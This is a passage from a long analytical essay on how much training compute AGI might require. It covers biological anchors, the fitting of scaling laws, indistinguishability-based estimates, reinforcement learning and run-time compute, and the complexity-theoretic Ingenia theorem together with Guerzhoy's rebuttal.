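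In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he mainly answers that the report sets a soft upper bound on AI timelines. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on year-long tasks. But by the time somebody can afford that approach, they can also use any cheaper method found earlier. Even the evolution anchor is useful on this reading, since people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

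Yudkowsky had already objected that an upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy method it assumes would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks something close to that design probably would work, given decades to refine it. Nobody has tested this with a human-sized network, which in Cotra's sense has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, nearly 200 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. Later models improved through reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as size, so they don't test the effect of size alone.

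The evolution anchor is also incomplete as an upper bound, because it counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Anyone repeating evolution would also have to simulate bodies, predators and weather. Cotra accepts that she may have left something out, and says this is partly why she didn't lower the figure to account for evolution's inefficiency.

An upper bound alone can still inform the estimate. Suppose somebody trusts only that bound and spreads a 90% probability evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude between 10²³ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, which puts 5% on each. If the largest run of 2026 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers have covered about seven and a half of those orders. This person would give transformative AI about a 37% chance of already being possible. If evolution had needed 10⁵⁹ FLOP instead, the chance would be about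 19%. Both figures depend on the even spread, which is an arbitrary choice.

If an upper bound on the compute AGI requires is below today's feasible limit, AGI can be built today. An upper bound above the limit doesn't rule this out, because the true requirement could still be on either side. This applies even to the evolution anchor, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above the limit.

### How the inputs fared

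Cotra's other inputs describe how quickly compute becomes affordable. Six years later, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks them using figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the growing length of training runs and put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when the data showed 200%.

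Altogether they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, the expected rate would multiply effective compute by about 2,200, and the actual rate would multiply it by about 1.5 million. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it to two to three years, because nobody can directly optimise a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Alexander explains the error differently, saying that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

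Alexander's verdict depends on the figure of 200%, one of several estimates. Byrnes's estimate of 1.3 times a year is exactly the rate that Alexander calls a failure. The two estimates are compatible if most of the gain came from better data and from reasoning, which Byrnes leaves out. But then it is less clear that the gain would lower the requirement for a brain-sized network that learns over long horizons. It's also too early to treat the revised date of 2030 as a success for the model. Alexander notes that the date matches current opinion, but that opinion could be wrong.

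Superforecasters did worse than Cotra on most of the same inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which about thirty of them answered questions close to Cotra's. Hadshar compared their answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
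| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI in Cotra's model | 2050 | about 2090 |

By 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Their forecasts were better than Cotra's only on algorithmic progress, where they had the easier question because the tournament asked about image recognition rather than transformative AI. The rate they predicted was still too slow. Epoch AI estimated in late 2022 that the compute needed for image recognition had been halving every nine months.

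The superforecasters didn't accept the model either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the tournament's organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Part of the gap may come from the definition in the direct question, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year.

### What the models of 2026 imply

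In 2020 Cotra thought her framework implied that the models of the time should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. The same comparison looks odd in 2026, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro does mathematics and writes programs with about half the computation of Cotra's estimate for a mouse's brain. The model uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which comes to 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second at a human reading speed of roughly five tokens a second.

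This supports Yudkowsky's view that brains and networks use computation in very different ways. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, since the model learned from text that people wrote and can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. But a count of operations misses these differences, and they may let a model with much less computing power than a brain do a lot of a person's work.

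The anchors can also be compared with training compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 if efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, 7 × 10²⁹ if it grew 3-fold, and 5 × 10³¹ if it grew 6-fold.

The lifetime anchor fits the evidence worst. Its unadjusted value of 10²⁴ FLOP is a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, and at the middle rate a run of 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds the adjusted median by a factor of about 70. If transformative AI needed so little compute, it should be possible by now. Anyone who still holds this view has to say that the requirement is in the upper part of the anchor's range, or that the economic effects haven't had time to appear.

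The short-horizon anchor is harder to judge, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 14 times too small at the middle rate but five times what is needed at the fast rate. Alexander considers this anchor already ruled out, citing METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, models can complete. By early 2026, models could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were approaching tasks that take about a day, but they still weren't AGI.

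But METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can manage, while Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience in each lesson during training. A model that learned from short lessons might still handle long tasks, as OpenAI's Dota system did. Ruling out the anchor would require a model that was trained with well over 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms and still fell short. Whether any such model exists depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

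The same distinction weakens Alexander's case against the long horizon. He argues that AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks, and many employees leave an AI company within a year. This shows that a worker with a shorter horizon can be useful, but not how much training experience a model needs to learn a new job as quickly as those employees did.

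The models of 2026 provide almost no evidence about the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, whose medians are all at least 60 times larger than a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, even at the fast rate. If you drop the lifetime anchor and halve the weight of the short-horizon one, the remaining weights add up to 85%. Rescaling them to 100% raises the weight of the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 35% and that of the possibility that every anchor is too low from 10% to 12%. The middle of the distribution moves up by perhaps an order of magnitude or two. Cotra nevertheless brought her own median date forward in 2022, from 2050 to 2040.

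## Estimates from scaling laws

A forecaster can also estimate the compute needed for AGI without comparing models to brains. Researchers have measured how a language model's loss falls as training runs grow, and the forecaster can extend that curve to the loss at which a model would be good enough to count as AGI. Choosing that loss is harder than extending the curve.

### The fitted law

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law of 2022 has the form

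loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from fitting the formula to models of many sizes. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the original values to four digits: E is 1.693, A is 406.4, α is 0.3392, B is 410.7 and β is 0.2849. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three parts come to

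1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92 nats per token.

More scale can't reduce the first part, so the only room for improvement is the excess loss, the other 0.23 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.)

If a developer always divides compute optimally between parameters and text, the excess loss shrinks as a power of compute. The exponent is αβ ÷ (α + β), which is 0.155 here, so halving the excess loss takes about 88 times as much compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with no irreducible part and an exponent of 0.050. By their formula, halving the total loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

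### Why the same curve can look cheap or hopeless

Suppose a developer divided GPT-3's compute well between model size and training data, then used 100 times as much compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum that scaling can approach, would fall by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again. A chart of total loss makes this improvement look small, because the first increase would lower total loss by only 6.5%, from 1.94 to 1.81.

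A model's abilities might depend on either number. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that the distance from the floor matters more, and that even a small decrease in it could make a model noticeably better.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says that its curve must eventually level off because text is partly unpredictable, though its data showed no sign of this. On that curve, a million times more compute halves the loss. Under the 2022 fit, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.94, because half of that is 0.97 and the fit has a floor of 1.69.

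Leaving out the floor also makes progress look slower than it is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six models from one family with and without this irreducible part. Dropping it changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse, so some of the difference between a million and 88 comes from the choice of formula.

### How well anyone knows the numbers

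Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was faulty because they averaged the errors over their models instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Margins of error as narrow as the ones they published would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had done fewer than 500. Their fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-fits the data and gets about 20, with a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a larger exponent.

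| Fit | Exponent for compute | Quantity that shrinks | Compute needed to halve it | Compute needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | Total loss | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | Excess loss | 88 times | 3 million times |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.16 | Excess loss | 76 times | 2 million times |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.178 | Excess loss | 49 times | 400,000 times |

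The last three rows all use Hoffmann and colleagues' data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula itself may also be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that an ordinary neural network predicts the losses about twice as accurately as the five-parameter formula does, and that the exponent for data seems to vary with model size.

Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier papers and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Within each set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference was due to poor fitting, which better software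 can fix. But in an artificial example, two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold.

Forecasts of AGI extend the curve by much more than a factor of 300. An estimate of 10³² FLOP, for example, is about 200 million times Chinchilla's compute.

### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) propose a way to decide how low the loss must go. Suppose a judge reads a scientific paper one token at a time and tries to work out whether a scientist or a model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if the judge can't tell by the end, the model must be at least as competent at the task as the people it imitates. They call this assumption "indistinguishability implies competence".

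An ideal judge deciding whether a person or the model wrote a text knows exactly how likely each would be to write every token. On average, each token shifts the log odds by the model's excess loss, provided that the floor in the scaling law is the true unpredictability of human text. With an excess of 0.1 nats, the odds grow by about 10% per token, so a judge who starts undecided reaches 10 to 1 after about 23 tokens. Chinchilla's excess is 0.23 nats, so the judge would reach the same odds after about ten tokens.

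To get through a whole paper of K tokens, the model must satisfy

K × excess loss per token < evidence the judge needs.

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 2.3 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 10). To stay below that over a 10,000-token paper, a model's excess loss must be under 0.00023 nats per token, a thousandth of Chinchilla's. With a scaling exponent of 0.155, cutting the excess loss a thousandfold takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ times Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 10⁴³ FLOP.

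Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a "slowdown", which is how many times as much text a person needs as an ideal judge. With a slowdown of 50, the excess can be as high as 0.0115 nats, and the compute requirement falls by eleven orders of magnitude, to about 10³² FLOP.

| Judge of a 10,000-token paper | Compute by the 2022 fit | Compute by the re-fit |
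|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10⁴³ FLOP | 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 times slower | 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 50 times slower | 10³² FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 250 times slower | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The same method can give a compute requirement that no computer is likely to meet or one that developers have probably already met, depending on how observant the judge is. The length of the task matters just as much. Under the 2022 fit, a paper ten times as long requires about three million times as much compute.

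Barnett chose a slowdown by asking how much coherent text Chinchilla could write. If it could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post, the slowdown is between 10 and 50. His central estimate for transformative AI was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound.

Epoch AI later built a forecast on the method. It polled its staff and got a median slowdown of 53, with tasks of between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. That range of lengths alone changes the compute requirement by about 13 orders of magnitude. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a log scale, so 10³² became 10³⁰. It chose the size of this adjustment by judgement. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI was 2029, though Epoch AI didn't present this as its overall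 view.

If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2022, the estimate of 10³² FLOP has fallen to about 1.5 × 10³⁰, and the re-fit's 10³⁰ has fallen to about 2 × 10²⁸, twice what Colossus 2 could do in nine months. Correcting a software setting in a 2022 paper therefore changes the required run from far out of reach to nearly feasible.

Researchers could measure the slowdown, which is an advantage over the brain-based estimates. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The volunteers earn rewards for being quick and for being right about as often as they expect. The same method could also predict how much compute a model needs to imitate good players of chess or Go, and researchers could compare that prediction with the compute it actually took.

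### Does indistinguishable mean competent?

Barnett and Besiroglu accept that their test is stricter than it needs to be. A Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to recognise, because no human plays the way it does. Similarly, a model might write excellent papers but use slightly too many semicolons, and an ideal judge would eventually notice. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound on the compute requirement.

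It may not be a true upper bound, though, because a model could pass the test without being able to do the work. A judge who sees only the text of a paper can't check whether anyone ran the experiments it reports, so a model that invents plausible measurements would do as well as one that can plan and run a study. The finished paper also leaves out months of failed ideas. If the model has to reproduce that work too, K should be much larger than 10,000.

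A low average loss doesn't guarantee convincing text, because loss measures how well a model predicts people's writing, not how good its own writing is. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that it has a 1% chance of producing a nonsense word at each token. It still gives human text 99% of the right probability at every step, so its excess loss is only 0.01 nats per token, which is low enough to pass with a slowdown of 50. But a 10,000-token paper by this model would contain about 100 nonsense words, and any reader would notice them. Developers can largely prevent this by never letting a model pick words to which it assigns a very low probability.

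The required loss is also within 0.0115 nats of the floor, which isn't known that precisely. The re-fit moved the estimate of the floor by 0.12 nats, and the new estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The floor might also differ from the true unpredictability of human text. For instance, a model with a short memory can't use a clue from 50 pages earlier, so its loss might level off above the true unpredictability. An ideal judge could then recognise the model's writing however large the model was.

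Finally, the curve describes internet text, while the task is science. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives some evidence that harder material has a flatter curve. For small transformers trained on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous one, the exponent for model size was about 0.98, compared with about 0.35 for ordinary English. If scientific reasoning is harder to learn than the average web page, the direct approach could underestimate the compute required.

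### Extending benchmark scores

Some forecasters extrapolate test scores instead of loss. Boaz Barak's guess of 10 to 100 trillion parameters came partly from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks scored so that 0 means guessing and 100 is roughly expert level. In 2022 models scored below 20 on many of the tasks. Barak noted that, on one group of them, models between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ parameters had gained about 4 points with each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take 15 tenfold increases. But Google's PaLM models were improving much faster, and the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein estimated that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks. The two estimates of the required model size differ by about fourteen orders of magnitude.

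*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) treats a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, as a proxy for AGI. Its fitted curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beyond 10²⁷ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute would add less than one point. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

Developers had passed 10²⁵ FLOP long before the paper appeared. GPT-4 used twice as much in 2023, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much in 2025. If the proxy were right, developers would have had enough compute for AGI years ago.

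The curve is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. Shukla sets it using only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the paper's figure. The paper also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' law this is the exponent for parameters, and the one for compute is less than half as large. The curve reaches 90% at about the compute used to train Claude 4.1, so the estimate implies that AGI takes roughly as much compute as a model that already existed.

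The flattening doesn't show a limit to ability, either. Scores can't exceed 100%, so any model that keeps improving will gain fewer points as it gets close. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, and by Shukla's curve it takes only 5.6 times as much compute. The same models would score far below 100% on a harder test.

A high score on MMLU-Pro also doesn't show that a model is AGI, because the benchmark leaves out too much. For example, no set of exam questions measures long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A benchmark can only give the compute requirement for AGI if it tests the hardest thing AGI has to do.

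### Reinforcement learning

The fitted laws describe models that learn by predicting text. Since about 2024, developers have also used more and more compute for reinforcement learning, where the relationship between compute and results is different.

When a model trains on 10,000 tokens of text, it gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. It therefore learns much less per FLOP. But that bit measures whether the model succeeded, which matters more than whether it matched the next word in a piece of internet text.

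The gains so far have been large. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, with people who enter programming and mathematics contests, and finds that each model was about one standard deviation better than the one before. Scoring one standard deviation above average is better than 84% of people, and scoring two above is better than 98%. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and the step from o1-preview to o1 was plausibly similar.

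Ordinary scaling had given a similar return. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. According to the 2022 fit, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by only 30%. If Redwood Research is right, the same increase can take a model from the level of an average candidate to one that beats five in six candidates. But this evidence all comes from exams and contests, and Redwood Research says its estimate has huge error bars.

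The cheap gains from reinforcement learning can't last, because they depend on it being a small share of the total training cost. Suppose it starts at 1% of the cost of a training run. Multiplying it by ten raises the cost of the whole run by only 9%, and multiplying it by ten again brings the total to roughly double the original. A third tenfold increase brings it to eleven times the original. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. A forecaster who extends the rate of improvement from o1 to o3 would be assuming that developers can keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly as they did when it was a small part of the cost.

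### Compute at run time

A model can also do better by thinking longer or by trying several times. Suppose it fails at 20% of its tasks and a checker can recognise success. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the failure rate falls to 4% with at most twice the compute per task. If training reduced failures as slowly as it reduces the excess loss, the same improvement would take about 30,000 times as much training compute. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no reliable checker.

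Long reasoning also affects the direct approach, which assumes that the model writes its paper straight through from the first token to the last, unlike a scientist. A model that can plan, write drafts and discard most of them might write a convincing paper at a higher loss than the calculation allows. That would lower the training requirement, but the scaling law can't be used to calculate by how much.

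The drawback is that users pay for this computation every time they use the model. Boaz Barak estimated in 2022 that replacing a person would take 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, since a worker thinks much more than they say and the system might need several attempts. He put the price at $10 to $100 an hour for every trillion parameters, so a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour.

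The chips of 2026 make this more affordable. A model with 5 trillion active parameters, about the size Colossus 2 could train in 100 days, needs 10¹³ FLOP per token. Generating a million tokens an hour would take about eight H100s running at 35% of their peak speed, and Colossus 2 could run roughly 150,000 copies of the model at that rate. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real number of copies would be lower. But if a model of that size could do a person's job by thinking for longer, the cost of running it would not be the obstacle.

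## The claimed proof that the size is astronomically large

Estimates from scaling laws range from amounts of compute developers already have to amounts nobody is likely to get. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to settle the matter with a proof that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data with a realistic amount of computation. If the proof is correct, the compute requirement is finite but so large that neither cheaper chips nor better algorithms will ever make it attainable.

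Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, but they argue that nobody could find it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), by contrast, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that people are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture.

### Dr Ingenia's task

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour without errors or bias and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

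Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of ones and zeros, and a situation is *n* bits long. Ingenia has to use these examples to produce a program that fits in the available memory and picks human-like behaviours in new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

The program succeeds if

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε(*n*).

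The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a question and people might give any of 10 of them. Random guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.1% of the time. The method can fail to find such a program on some attempts, as long as its chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast either.

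### What makes a problem intractable

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, explains intractability with the example of making the tastiest possible salad at a salad bar. If you take every ingredient you like, you check each one once, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 checks. But some ingredients you like may taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of finding the best salad, you have to consider all combinations, and each extra ingredient doubles their number. With 30 ingredients, there are about a billion salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one a second. At a billion a second, 60 ingredients would take about 37 years and 90 would take 39 billion years.

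Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, for example in *n*² or *n*³ steps for an input of size *n*. If no method does, the problem is intractable. They normally judge a method by its worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size.

NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is easy to check, even if finding one is hard. One example is whether you can seat wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient way to solve it would give you an efficient way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, meaning that no efficient method can solve them, but nobody has proved it.

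Researchers usually show that a problem is hard with a reduction, which uses a method for solving one problem to solve another. For instance, sorting a list and looking at the middle gives its median. So if finding the median were very hard, sorting would be too.

### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive example strings, each labeled yes or no, with a guarantee that one of two cases holds, and you must decide which. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. For strings of 1,000 bits, "noticeably" could mean being right more than 50.00000003% of the time. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

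Now suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. You could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

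All of these steps are efficient, so Ingenia's method would give you an efficient solution to an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, Ingenia's method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### From the theorem to astronomical resources

They conclude that a learning method might work in trivially simple situations, but would need an astronomical amount of time and data for situations as complex as those people face. Because Ingenia has perfect data and only a very low bar to meet, they regard the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They also argue that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because an efficient way to build and assemble the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole. In a press release that ScienceBlog reprinted, Olivia Guest said of attempts to reach AGI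 with machine learning that "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

The number of possible behaviours does grow at an extraordinary rate. Even if every situation calls only for a yes or a no, a complete way of behaving has to specify an answer for each situation:

| Length of a situation | Number of situations | Number of ways to answer all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits |
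| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | a number with about 3 × 10³⁰⁰ digits |

A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text. By comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, according to the University of Salzburg lecture notes *What is Intelligence?*

But a huge number of possibilities doesn't necessarily make learning hard. Suppose each question is a string of 1,000 bits, and the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of certain bits are ones. The learner has to find out which bits count, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, one for every selection of bits. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong rules, so after 1,020 examples the chance that any wrong rule survives is about one in a million. The examples form a set of simultaneous equations, which a computer can solve in roughly 1,000³ steps, or a billion,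 without checking the rules one by one. A laptop could learn to answer all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible questions correctly from those 1,020 examples.

A small change can make the same task very hard. If somebody flips one answer in ten at random, no one knows an efficient way to find the rule, although a few thousand examples still contain enough information to identify it. The number of possible rules is the same in both versions.

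Ingenia's difficulty also lies mainly in searching for the program, not in collecting data. If a program of *K* bits would answer every yes-or-no question correctly, about 7*K* examples are enough to rule out nearly every program of that length that is wrong more than 10% of the time. For a program as long as GPT-3's 2.8 trillion bits of parameters, that is about 20 trillion examples, fewer than the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Training doesn't find a program by testing every candidate, which would be hopeless.

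The theorem also gives no figure in FLOP. NP-hardness is about how the number of steps grows with n, the number of bits in a situation, and 2ⁿ and 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰ both grow exponentially. For situations of 1,000 bits, the first is about 10³⁰¹ steps and the second is 1,024. So even if the theorem applied perfectly to human behaviour, we wouldn't know whether AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP or 10³⁰⁰.

### Guerzhoy's reply

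Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour at all. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The reduction feeds Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently.
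2. The proof therefore works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such source.
3. Human behaviour is a single source with a great deal of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.
4. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and fail on other sources.
5. So the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

The appendix to *Reclaiming AI* supports the second step, which is the important one. Guerzhoy quotes a passage from it in which the learning method must work "regardless of the distribution". The theorem holds under that definition, but it means only that some simple functions are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

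Cryptography supplies an example of such a function. Suppose a person answers every question by encrypting it with a secret key and reading off the first bit of the result. A short program containing the key could reproduce all the answers, but if the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can learn to predict them from examples. A method that has to work on every source has to work on this person too. But nobody behaves like this, so Ingenia's method doesn't need to handle this case.

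The salad bar shows the same difference between the worst case and a case with structure. Finding the best salad takes so long because any combination might taste like anything. If a salad's taste were just the sum of its ingredients' tastes, you could find the best one by tasting each ingredient once and taking all the ones you like. Guerzhoy gives a similar example from logic. In the SAT problem, you have to make a list of conditions true at once, where each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. But an efficient method exists if no condition has more than two parts, so you have to look at a particular list before claiming that it is hard.

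He also shows that the same argument leads to false conclusions about other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on the examples coming from people, so you could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no one can train a network to recognise what is in them. Researchers trained such a network in 2012. The argument would also imply that a computer can't learn to distinguish dark pictures from bright ones. There must therefore be an error in the step from the theorem to any particular task.

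The same flaw undermines the claim of a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier than the real one by providing perfect data and setting a low bar for success, but they also made it harder by requiring success on every source. Nobody can say which effect is larger without studying the actual source. Guerzhoy says he hasn't shown the reverse, that AGI is achievable by learning.

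Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. They have stressed that their sources aren't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows nonsense strings that no person would produce. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which leaves open the possibility that the right assumptions would make the problem tractable. Radboud University lists a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest on what could go wrong when psychologists combine their field with AI, but this is advice to researchers and doesn't repair the proof.

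### Children

People learn to behave like those around them within a lifetime. Cotra estimates that a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in less than an hour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation, so a child's way of learning is a method that Ingenia could use. If human behaviour were intractable to learn, it would be hard to explain how children learn it.

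A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution gave children brains that pick up language and social life easily, and that the computationally demanding search may have happened before they were born. But even Cotra's evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, far below 10³⁰¹.

Evolution's task may have been easier than Ingenia's, though, because whatever behaviour evolution produced would have counted as natural for that species. Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists, which can be much harder. This difference may not matter for AGI, which has to be as capable as people but needn't be a copy of them.

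The child therefore shows that a learner with the right built-in assumptions, which computer scientists call inductive biases, can learn human behaviour with modest resources. It doesn't show that anyone can find those assumptions with modest resources. Guerzhoy accepts that people might never find them, but says nobody has proved that they won't.

### Trained language models

Language models are a more direct test, because van Rooij and colleagues say their argument also covers substantial parts of the mind, including language. Here the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next token. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time. Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 nats means it typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 15%, nearly 5,000 times the rate for random guessing. Even a program that always guesses "the" would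 do far better than chance, since about one English word in twenty is "the".

Van Rooij and colleagues expect existing systems to look human in casual tests and very different in rigorous ones. They say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves. That may be true without being a serious defect. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, a program that fails in one of every million possible situations fails in about 10²⁹⁵ of them, but a user might never meet one. Ingenia's own standard measures how often a program succeeds on situations drawn from life, so the number of possible failures does not determine whether a program meets it.

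They also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to reconcile with Chinchilla's results. They could answer that any one model handles only texts up to a certain length, while the theorem is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. But people also deal with situations of limited length, and a developer who wants to build AGI only needs a system that can handle those.

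Beating chance at predicting text is still very weak evidence that a model could become AGI, because a program that always predicts "the" also beats chance. The success of language models is a good reason to reject applying the theorem to text, but it gives little reason to think that more scale will be enough for AGI.

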